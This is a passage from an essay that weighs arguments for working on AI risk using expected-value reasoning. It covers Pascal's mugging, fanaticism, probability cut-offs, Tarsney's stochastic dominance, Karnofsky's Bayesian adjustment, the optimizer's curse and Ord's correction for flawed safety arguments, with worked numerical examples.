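In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that both sides had been discussing the wrong probability. In his example, everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for the victim's wallet. Suppose the victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, and the coin will decide the fate of ten trillion people. Since the coin would have landed heads half the time anyway, handing over the wallet saves five people in expectation. When the victim objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%. But the probability that handing over the wallet changes the outcome is only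 one in two trillion.

The stranger's answer fails because, even if hell is likely, handing over the wallet is extremely unlikely to prevent it. Similarly, a p(doom) of 10% isn't enough to save the argument for working on AI. That argument depends on the difference-making probability, the chance that the work prevents doom, which can't be higher than p(doom) and may be far lower.

A very high p(doom) can even weaken the case for working on AI risk. Someone who believes that catastrophe will remain 99.9999% likely after everyone has done their best must also believe that the whole field has at most a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it.

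Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough, because the outcome is still unsettled and most of his readers are about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. But almost everyone is a few acquaintances away from someone powerful, including people pushing in the opposite direction, so these connections don't show that any one person has much influence.

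Some defenders answered that they mention a high p(doom) when discussing what a government or society should do. The missing premise is then that a large collective effort could substantially reduce the risk, which Thornley agreed is much easier to accept. But a person choosing a career controls only their own part of such an effort.

### One person among ten thousand

Suppose the world has 8 billion people, and 10,000 of them spend their careers on AI safety and together lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point.

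1. The group's chance of making the difference is 0.01.
2. Each person's average share is 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 10^-6, or one in a million.
3. In expectation, each person saves 10^-6 × 8 billion = 8,000 lives.

For comparison, a doctor who gives $15,000 a year for forty years to buy bed nets will have given $600,000, enough to save about 120 lives at $5,000 each. The safety career looks almost seventy times better, even counting only people alive today.

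The percentage point is an assumption, though, and the number of lives each person saves is proportional to it. If the 10,000 people lower the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, each saves 80 lives in expectation and the doctor saves more. The average can also mislead someone deciding whether to join, because early researchers may take the most promising projects and leave less for those who come later. If the group's effect grows with the logarithm of its size, the ten-thousandth person adds about a ninth of the average, or roughly 870 lives.

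If all 10,000 people dismissed a one-in-a-million chance as too small to act on, nobody would do the work and the percentage point would be lost. A reader of Thornley's argument made this point by changing his story so that each wallet really does make heads slightly more likely, and enough wallets would guarantee it. If everyone refuses because their own wallet makes so little difference, they may all end up in hell for the sake of keeping their wallets.

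This shows that the group should want its members to contribute, but not how much one person must give up. A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum put an individual's contribution at around 50 in a million and still considered a whole career at those odds Pascalian. He said he wouldn't devote his life to a religion that promised infinite bliss if it had the same chance of being true and of his making the difference. Voting seemed fine to him because it takes so little time. Someone replied that people wouldn't usually call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a one-in-20,000 chance of winning and a ticket price below its expected value. Both comparisons are fair, since buying one such ticket is sensible but few people would spend forty years' pay on tickets.

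### Risks that people already take seriously

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risks, argues that a probability of one in a million is too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging, because people routinely act on smaller ones.

- **Air travel.** A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and a failure that causes a fatal crash is much rarer than one in a million flights. Airlines still use planes that can fly on their remaining engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never see.
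- **Crossing the road.** Lewis estimates that not looking both ways carries a risk of injury of about eight in a million per crossing. A person who crossed once a day without looking for eighty years would have roughly one chance in five of being hurt.
- **Voting.** In a close election with 50 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote might be one in 5 million. If the better government would leave each of 50 million people $500 better off, the vote is worth $5,000 to the country in expectation.
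- **Asteroids.** The chance of a planet-killing impact is somewhere between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers keep watch.

These cases refute a blanket rule against acting on one-in-a-million chances, but they don't settle how much to sacrifice for one. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make a similar argument with seat belts and helmets. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing them isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrarily large sacrifices at the same odds. Fastening a seat belt takes only a few seconds. Lewis claims only that a project at these odds should be judged on its costs and benefits, like any other.

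The flying example differs from AI in another way. If a safety measure prevents one crash per million flights, it will almost certainly prevent at least one over ten million flights. The 10,000 AI careers all concern the same event, and there is a 99% chance that together they make no difference to whether it happens. Someone could reasonably care about this difference, but they would be objecting to a 1% chance, which hardly anyone calls tiny.

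A philosopher who replied to Lewis suggested that a small probability isn't suspicious if solid evidence supports it. Astronomers might have good reason to say that a new telescope has one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction, and if so, we should use that number like any other. The probabilities in a mugging, however, are more or less invented and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. This lack of evidence may be closer to what many critics of AI safety have in mind than the size of the probability. When they call the argument Pascalian, they often mean that its proponents want people to change laws or careers because of someone's subjective beliefs, without a track record to check them against. Replying that p(doom) is 10% doesn't answer that objection, because the 10% is also a subjective belief.

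The comparison with safety engineering also assumes that the work helps, which Matthews had questioned in 2015. Another reader pointed out that Thornley's stranger either improves the odds or does nothing, whereas people in AI safety believe that some respected projects in their own field increase the risk, and disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that the chance of causing a catastrophe belongs in the calculation. Suppose a career will shift the risk by one in a million in one direction or the other:

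| Confidence that the work helps | Net chance of preventing catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 in 10 million | 6,400 |
| 60% | 2 in 10 million | 1,600 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −2 in 10 million | −1,600 |

The possibility of many gods undermines Pascal's wager in much the same way. But research and argument can give people reasons to think one kind of AI project helps more than it harms, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about which god rewards belief.

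### Fanaticism and the devil's bargain

Some versions of the argument do rely on tiny probabilities. Accepting them seems to require fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worth less than some tiny chance of a large enough good. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets that will certainly save one life or fund speculative research into running human minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research might lead to infinitely many blissful lives, but its chance of success may be only one in 10^100. Anyone who goes by expected value must still choose the research, even if the number of future lives is finite, as long as it exceeds 10^100.

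Most people react by rejecting fanaticism. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to do that consistently. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by a tenth of one percent.

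| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks good on its own, but someone who accepts them all has given up a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that only three responses are possible, and each is unattractive. The reckless response is to accept every trade, and recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. The timid response is to refuse at some point, which means holding that no prize, however large, could make up for a very slight drop in the chance of winning. The third is to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

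Wilkinson uses a similar sequence to argue for fanaticism, with only a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since someone might find timidity less absurd than the final gamble. He also challenges the intuition that fanaticism must be wrong. In the studies he cites, many people treated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than a safe one, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people often treat 1% as zero, their intuitions about one in 10^100 may be unreliable. The studies give a reason to distrust the intuition against fanaticism, but they don't show that fanaticism is correct.

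The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to the long-run defence of expected value on the grounds that people live only once. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that a great many people make choices in it. But even that many choices aren't enough when the odds are extreme. If there were one gamble for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, and each had a one in 10^100 chance of success, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about 10^-20. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but the defence would then depend on a claim about cosmology.

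Infinite rewards are another problem for fanatics. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite reward, which revives a worse form of Pascal's original wager. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* quotes an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek: someone who decides to worship God only if they win a one-in-a-billion lottery still has an infinite expected reward, because a billionth of infinity is infinite. The calculation therefore gives them no reason to prefer worshipping now.

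### Putting a ceiling on value

The most natural way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit. On this view, 10^693 happy years may be hardly better than 10^692, because both are close to the limit. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt that a limit applies to saving lives, or to suffering, since the billionth year of agony seems no less bad than the first.

They illustrate the problem with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might refuse to exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large. Changing the raffle to give a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999 is clearly an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each saving ten times as many people in the likelier case and one fewer in the other, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves no one. The timid person refused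 this gamble, so they must reject one of the steps or deny that a thousand improvements add up to an improvement.

A ceiling on value also makes the importance of helping people depend on strangers who have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the most value the universe can contain is 100 points, and every ten billion good lives closes half the remaining distance to that ceiling. If there are no other lives, creating ten billion adds 50 points. If distant galaxies have already contained a hundred billion, creating ten billion more adds about 0.05. It seems absurd that helping people here could matter a thousand times less because of what happened in other galaxies.

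Wilkinson raises a related objection. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to learn how well people's lives went in ancient Egypt before choosing between two charities today, even though no present decision can affect those lives. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the argument's premises against challenges from other philosophers. The objection is strongest for people who measure the value of the world by adding up everyone's welfare. People who care mainly about the difference they make have less reason to include the Egyptians.

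### Ignoring small chances

A more direct solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). If the cut-off is one in a million, Pascal's estimate of 10^-16 counts as zero, so he keeps his wallet. Petra Kosonen argues that the approach also helps with a puzzle in population ethics, the conclusion that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends rounding as a response to what people can know, without claiming that unlikely outcomes lack value.

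The main difficulty is that the size of a probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a free lottery has ten million tickets, each paying a slightly different prize of at least $1 million. The chance of winning any particular prize is one in ten million, which is below the cut-off. A person who ignored every outcome below the cut-off would see no reason to take a ticket, even though any ticket is certain to make them rich.

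Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix in which a person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the extreme ends, except to break ties, rather than ignoring each unlikely outcome separately. In the lottery, this removes a few of the smallest and largest prizes and leaves millions of others, so the ticket is worth taking. The mugger's reward is still ignored because it falls at one of the extreme ends.

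The repair doesn't help when many people share a project. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, each of the 10,000 AI safety workers would ignore their one-in-a-million chance, yet a government employing all of them would go ahead under the same rule, because together they have one chance in 100. The same problem arises for a single person crossing the road, who could ignore the small risk of not looking each time and so run a large risk over a lifetime. A supporter of cut-offs can apply them to whole policies, but then needs a rule for deciding which acts belong to the same policy.

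Any cut-off also looks arbitrary. If people ignore chances below one in a million, a chance of 1.01 in a million could justify enormous sacrifices, while a chance of 0.99 in a million would justify none. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends some tolerance, arguing that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision. Wilkinson replies that the cut-off would need the same tolerance, so people could ignore a chance of two in a million, then three, and eventually a chance of any size.

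*Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* describes a less arbitrary proposal by Kaj Sotala, in which a person ignores any chance that they could not expect to come up even once in a lifetime of similar bets. Someone who will face a thousand such bets would ignore chances below one in 1,000. This suits a gambler who wants to avoid ruin, but someone helping future generations has reason to count bets whose benefits come after their death.

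### When long shots become optional

Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to try to justify ordinary gambles without requiring anyone to pay Pascal's mugger. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level. A 60% chance of winning $100 dominates a 50% chance of winning $100, so nobody should choose the second. But a 60% chance of $200 doesn't dominate a certain $100, because the certain option has a better chance of reaching $100. The principle of rejecting dominated options is hard to dispute, though it seems to leave most real decisions open.

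It becomes much more demanding when people are unsure about everything their choice doesn't affect. Tarsney's example is a young woman choosing a retirement fund. She cares about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on other assets whose future value she can't predict. Someone who wants the world to go as well as possible is in a similar position, because they don't know how much good the world will contain apart from their own contribution.

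Suppose a donor's best guess about the number of good lives in the rest of the world is typically off by 1,000, and the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponentially thinning tails. The donor can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200. Considered alone, the gamble doesn't dominate, since it usually saves nobody. But the donor cares about the total number of good lives. The gamble gives a 45.34% chance that this total is at least 100 above the best guess, while the certain option gives 45.29%. The chances that the total is no more than 100 below the best guess are 54.84% with the gamble and 54.80% with the certain option. The gamble also gives a slightly higher chance of reaching every other level, so it dominates and the donor ought to take it.

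Now replace the gamble with a long shot, and consider any total below the donor's best guess. In the cases where the world would otherwise fall short of it, saving one life for certain closes the gap about one time in 1,000. A gamble with a lower chance of success closes it less often than that, however many lives it would save. So the long shot can't dominate, and the donor may turn it down. In this example the dividing line is roughly

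**lives the certain option saves ÷ typical error about the rest of the world**

which is one in 1,000 here. If the donor's typical error were a billion lives, it would be one in a billion, and *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* reports that Tarsney has suggested about that figure for practical purposes.

This dividing line has an advantage over a fixed cut-off because it depends much less on how a project is split. When 10,000 people share a project, each person's chance of success becomes 10,000 times smaller, but so does the good each could do for certain elsewhere, and the dividing line falls at the same rate.

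One limit of the approach is that it permits people to refuse the mugger but doesn't require them to, so a donor who pays him makes no mistake. It also doesn't help those who care more about the difference they personally make than about the total. And what a donor must do can depend on how uncertain they are about distant galaxies, which is similar to the problem with a ceiling on value, but milder. Tarsney accepts this dependence and argues that it is less strange than it first appears.

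### Which versions of the AI argument this affects

The table applies Tarsney's line to several AI projects, using a typical error of a billion lives. The alternative to each is bed nets, which save a life for every $5,000 spent. Each career costs the $600,000 that the doctor would have donated. The figure for the ordinary gift comes from the earlier example in which $10 billion lowers the risk from 5% to 4.5%.

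| Choice | Chance of preventing catastrophe | Lives bed nets would save | Chance below which refusal is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 careers | 1 in 100 | 1.2 million | about 1 in 800 |
| One of those careers | 1 in a million | 120 | about 1 in 8 million |
| A $1,000 gift | 5 × 10^-10 | 0.2 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| A $1,000 gift with Bostrom's reduction in risk | 10^-20 | 0.2 | 2 × 10^-10 |

The case for the collective effort doesn't depend on fanaticism. Someone who believes that 10,000 people can lower the risk by a percentage point has an ordinary reason to support them, as they would for a vaccine programme with one chance in 100 of stopping a pandemic. They can accept a ceiling on value, a probability cut-off at one in a million or Tarsney's rule and still favour the work, so long as the ceiling isn't so low that billions of deaths count for almost nothing.

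A strict cut-off applied to each person separately could rule out both the single career and the ordinary gift, but the same reasoning would rule out voting. Under Tarsney's approach they pass, because their small chances belong to a project with a substantial one. The weak point is the assumption about how much the project achieves. If the 10,000 people lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the gift is scaled down in the same way, all three fall below the cut-off. People may then decline, even though the safety career still saves more lives in expectation than the doctor's donations.

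Only the case in the last row, whose value comes entirely from assuming an enormous future, clearly depends on fanaticism or something close to it. People can reject this version of the argument and still believe that future people matter, but they would have to accept some form of timidity or agree with Tarsney that such gambles are optional.

Yudkowsky rejects this version too, despite his reputation for arguing from huge stakes. He says that people concerned with existential risk shouldn't multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts, because a project with a tiny chance of saving the world should lose out to a project with a better chance. He accepts that each dollar adds only a tiny probability of success, provided that the project as a whole has a serious chance. That condition is hardest for the most pessimistic people in the field to meet. One LessWrong commenter proposed giving up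 on AI alignment if its chance of success was below about one in 1,000, and said he would withdraw the objection if the chance was above 1%.

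## Correcting an estimate for its own unreliability

Deciding whether a project clears a bar such as one chance in 1,000 requires an estimate of its chances, and that estimate may be badly wrong. It makes sense to allow for error, but doing so lowers some estimates and raises others, and each side in the argument about AI tends to use the correction that helps it. Critics say that shaky claims about doing enormous good should be given much less weight, while people who worry about AI say that shaky claims that AI is safe deserve little trust.

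### Discounting a large promise

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for the discount in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was answering people who multiplied guesses together and gave to whichever charity scored highest. Some of them had told GiveWell that charities working against human extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would be enough. Karnofsky thought acting on such estimates was a mistake, even if they were as likely to be too low as too high.

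He explained why with restaurant reviews. One restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 averaging 4.75. The second is clearly the safer choice. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handles this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. Doing the same for the restaurants lowers the first to 3.97 and the second only to 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what someone would expect before seeing evidence about the particular case.

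Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to work out a more general version. It assumes that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If *s* is the spread of the prior (its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average) and *e* is the spread of the error, then

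**adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ s² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)**

The corrected estimate is an average of the prior expectation and the new estimate, in which the more uncertain number counts for less. Suppose a donor expects a charity to do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and then reads an estimate that a new charity does 1,000. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 10, it gets a hundredth of the weight of the donor's prior expectation, and the result is (1 + 0.01 × 1,000) ÷ 1.01, or about 10.9.

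| Error in the estimate of 1,000 | Weight relative to the prior | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 500.5 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1/10,000 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1.001 |

A rough estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 barely changes what the donor believed before seeing it. An error that large may not sound outrageous for a rough estimate, since it means the true value could easily be zero or 2,000.

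Karnofsky also uses the formula to answer Pascal's mugger. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the mugger promises *X* units of good with an error of *X*, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), or just under 1/X. A promise of a million units is worth about a millionth of a unit, and a bigger promise is worth even less. Someone who instead multiplies the promise by 0.0001, because they think it is 99.99% likely to be nonsense, would still value it at 100 units. Karnofsky warned that discounts like this look conservative but are far too small, because they don't grow with the size of the claim.

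Karnofsky didn't expect donors to run the formula, since they would have to quantify their prior, which depends on the reference class, the set of past cases they compare the new one with. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. One reader, David Barry, showed how much the prior matters. He took an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this figure came from the best 5% of programmes. A typical programme would then need about $4,500 to save a life if the costs of most programmes span four orders of magnitude, but about $260 if they span only one. Karnofsky preferred to rely on judgement and to put more weight on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of evidence.

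### Why the best-looking option disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a further problem, which arises when choosing among several estimates. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of them are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment is about 2. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest tends to be one with an upward error.

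The expected disappointment shrinks when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 the paper originally reported.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that an overrated option can still be the right choice. In the example with true values one standard deviation apart, the option that looks best is the best 73% of the time. Picking the option with the highest estimate works less well when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among fifteen well-studied charities and fifteen speculative ones. In both groups, the true number of lives saved per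 million dollars had the same average and a spread of 100. But the errors in the estimates had a spread of 50 for the well-studied charities and 200 for the speculative ones.

A donor who simply took the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and usually should not have. Ignoring the speculative group altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. The remedy, which Smith and Winkler proposed, is to multiply each estimate by

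**1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)**

which is 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. This is Amodei's formula with a prior mean of zero. (Karnofsky never mentioned the optimizer's curse directly, as Coverage Critic (2019) notes, but his adjustment corrects for it.) With the correction, the donor chose a well-studied charity 90% of the time and picked the better kind in three cases out of four.

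However, the factor depends on how much the charities' true values differ as well as on the size of the errors. If the true values in the speculative group had a spread of 400, the factor for its estimates would also be 0.8. AI safety projects might vary that widely, with most achieving nothing and a few achieving a great deal, but nobody has measured their results well enough to know. Even GiveWell, which has data from trials, makes no explicit correction for the curse and relies on close scrutiny to reduce it. It does multiply the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

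titotal later applied the curse to rankings of existential risks in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026). The worry is reasonable. Someone who looks through many speculative dangers and announces the worst has probably overrated it. But one reader objected that the model assumes from the start that likely threats are almost absent, and that nobody in it revises an estimate in the light of evidence. A figure like 50,000 then mostly reflects how rare the modeller took serious threats to be.

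### How quickly the prior thins out

MIRI, which had an interest in the matter, paid for Steven Kaas's reply to Karnofsky, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). Kaas accepted the basic point and illustrated it with an invention called the metawidget. It has a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worthless, so its expected value is 0.51. An analyst who finds the right value half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, reports that it is worth 100. The report raises the expected value only to 0.54.

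He warned, though, that if the person who made an estimate has already marked it down for seeming too good to be true, a donor who discounts it again for the same reason may go too far. His main objection was to the bell curve, whose very thin tails make extreme values almost impossible. A value ten standard deviations from the middle is about 10^22 times less likely than one at the middle. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, had pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities in rich ones. A bell-curve prior gives a charity one chance in hundreds of billions of being even seven standard deviations above the middle, so anyone who had relied on one would have dismissed the vaccines.

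Kaas tried a prior with thicker tails. Suppose every charity saves at least ten lives per million dollars, and the chance of finding one that saves at least *X* is (10 ÷ X) to the power 1.5. For 1,000 lives the chance is one in 1,000, and for 100,000 lives it is one in a million. The table also shows results for other powers. The last two columns multiply each claim by its chance, as if the claim were either right or worthless.

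| Power | Chance of 1,000 lives | Chance of 100,000 lives | 1,000 × its chance | 100,000 × its chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the top row, which is Kaas's example, the larger claim starts out behind by only a factor of ten. Moderately good evidence could make up the difference, and most of the million charities it has to beat are not trying to save as many lives as possible. In the bottom row, the chance falls more slowly than the claim grows, so larger promises are always more attractive and the mugger's argument works again.

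Karnofsky agreed that this was the crucial question. He thought that any reasonable prior must fall faster than 1/X, because the alternative had strange implications. Kaas replied that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and people can't choose a probability because they like the decisions it leads to, so someone who wants to ignore the mugger still needs a reason to think the mugger is lying. Kaas seems right, although a strange implication can be a sign that the model is wrong somewhere.

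Strong evidence can overcome even a very low prior. The odds against meeting a particular acquaintance in a foreign city may be billions to one, yet a traveller who sees and talks to the person is soon sure who it is. Karnofsky gave a similar example with a random number between 1 and 10^100. Each number starts with a probability of 10^-100, and looking at the result can raise the probability of one of them above 50%. Whether a low prior should settle the question about AI depends on whether anyone can get evidence that strong.

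To show how low a prior would have to be, Kaas cited a talk by Anna Salamon, who had estimated that research on AI risk saved eight lives per dollar, 40,000 times as many as bed nets. If the research either saves that many or does no good at all, a donor who prefers bed nets must give the estimate less than one chance in 40,000. But the estimate could also be a thousand times too high, and the research would still do some good. That rate can't hold for long, because about $1 billion would then save everyone alive, which makes sense only if extinction was certain before the spending and impossible afterwards. Kaas guessed that the estimate was too high, but by less than a factor of 10,000.

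Karnofsky responded that he had always agreed that the adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity. In his view, it defeats a charity that has no strong case for its own effectiveness and relies instead on the size of the stakes. He added that his prior was about how actions compare with one another, and that saving a life today also has long-term effects. Counting those effects narrows the gap between ordinary charity and work to prevent extinction.

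### Raising a low estimate of risk

The physicists who declared particle colliders safe faced the opposite problem, since their estimates were extremely low. Ord and colleagues start from the fact that a catastrophe can happen in two ways. Either the argument for safety is sound and the unlikely event happens anyway, or the argument is flawed and the event happens. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The two cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

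P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that both *X* and *A* are true is the chance of *A* times the chance of *X* given *A*, written P(X|A). Doing the same for the other case gives

**P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)**

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a disaster X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. Across a billion situations with a report of this quality, X would be expected to occur about 1,000 times where the argument was flawed and about once where it was sound.

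- In 999 million of them the argument is sound, and about one ends in catastrophe.
- In the other million the argument is flawed, and about 1,000 end in catastrophe.

That makes about 1,001 catastrophes in a billion, or just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of that risk comes from the flawed arguments, so lowering the report's own figure hardly changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. If 10^-40 replaces one in a billion in the formula, the answer is still about one in a million.

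The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that if all medical journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted. Many errors never lead to a retraction. High stakes don't prevent mistakes either. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

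Their most relevant example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. One analysis put the yearly risk of a particular disaster there below two in a billion, but took about thirty steps to reach this figure. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Once they allowed for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The argument was flawed but the collider was still safe, so P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, can be very small.

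That number is the hardest one in the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider. They also consider the complaint that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since no argument for the safety of pencils is perfect. They reply that because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A danger with a plausible mechanism doesn't cancel so easily. But critics would say that this reply depends heavily on what counts as plausible, and people disagree about whether the proposed mechanisms for an AI catastrophe qualify.

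### Using both corrections

Karnofsky and Ord discussed this in the comments under Karnofsky's 2011 post. Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting, and compared this to IQ tests, where someone who scores 150 on one test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought Karnofsky might be confusing the question of whether to choose by expected value with the question of how to calculate it. In a later comment he added that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for cases like the mugger's. Karnofsky thought that Ord's paper used the method he had criticised. The paper allows a 90% chance that its own argument is wrong, but the remaining 10% still raises a risk of one in a billion to about one in 10 million. To Karnofsky this resembled giving the mugger a 0.01% chance of being right and paying him anyway.

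A probability can't be higher than 1, so a 10% chance that a safety argument is wrong can add at most ten percentage points to the risk. The mugger, however, can promise any amount. The method in *Probing the Improbable* is therefore safe for estimating how likely a catastrophe is, but it can be exploited once someone multiplies the result by unlimited stakes.

Otherwise the two corrections are much the same. Both move an unreliable estimate towards what a person would believe without it, and P(X|not A) serves as the prior. The correction lowers an estimate of enormous good, which usually starts above the prior, and raises the very low risk estimate in a claim of near-perfect safety, which starts below it. Ord and colleagues say that extremely high estimates of risk should come down for the same reason.

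But the changes are very different in size. Suppose an argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, and without it a person would put the risk at 1%.

- If the argument gives a risk of one in a billion, the corrected figure is about 0.2%, which is two million times higher.
- If it gives 50%, the corrected figure is 40.2%, about a fifth lower.

This helps explain why people worried about AI often bring up model uncertainty, which seriously weakens a confident claim of safety but barely changes a p(doom) of 50%. They apply it to estimates of survival as well as danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting another billion years. Sceptics prefer Karnofsky's adjustment because they are usually considering how much good a donation or a career will do. That estimate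 can be too high by a factor of a million, and discounting it can change the decision.

Each side also tends not to apply this correction to its own assumptions. In the comments on Kaas's reply, Yudkowsky objected to people who accept a prior of 10^-50 without question, then cite expert overconfidence to reject any evidence strong enough to overcome it. That prior is also an extreme probability, and the argument behind it may be wrong. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bell curve is the wrong shape for the value of charities, that chance matters far more than the 10^-22 calculated from the curve. The correction also applies to people who raise their estimate of the risk because safety arguments can fail, since the arguments for a particular safety project can fail too.

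A person can make both corrections, since they apply to different parts of the calculation. In an invented example, a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk of AI killing everyone at one in a million, but gives the argument a 10% chance of being wrong and would put the risk at 2% if it were. The corrected risk is about 0.2%. The supporters of a $1 billion research programme say that it would remove a tenth of that risk. The sceptic gives them a 5% chance of being right and assumes that otherwise the programme would achieve nothing, so the programme is expected to remove a two-hundredth of the risk. With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is as follows.

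| | Programme's claim at face value | Programme's claim discounted |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk left at one in a million** | 830 | 42 |
| **Risk raised to 0.2%** | 1.7 million | 83,000 |

The same money would save about 200,000 lives if spent on bed nets. Only someone who raises their estimate of the risk and then trusts the programme completely would prefer the programme. Making both corrections raises the result a hundredfold, but bed nets would still save more lives. If the supporters had a 15% chance of being right instead of 5%, the programme would save about 250,000 lives, more than the bed nets. As in the earlier examples of careers and donations, the answer depends mainly on how much the work achieves.

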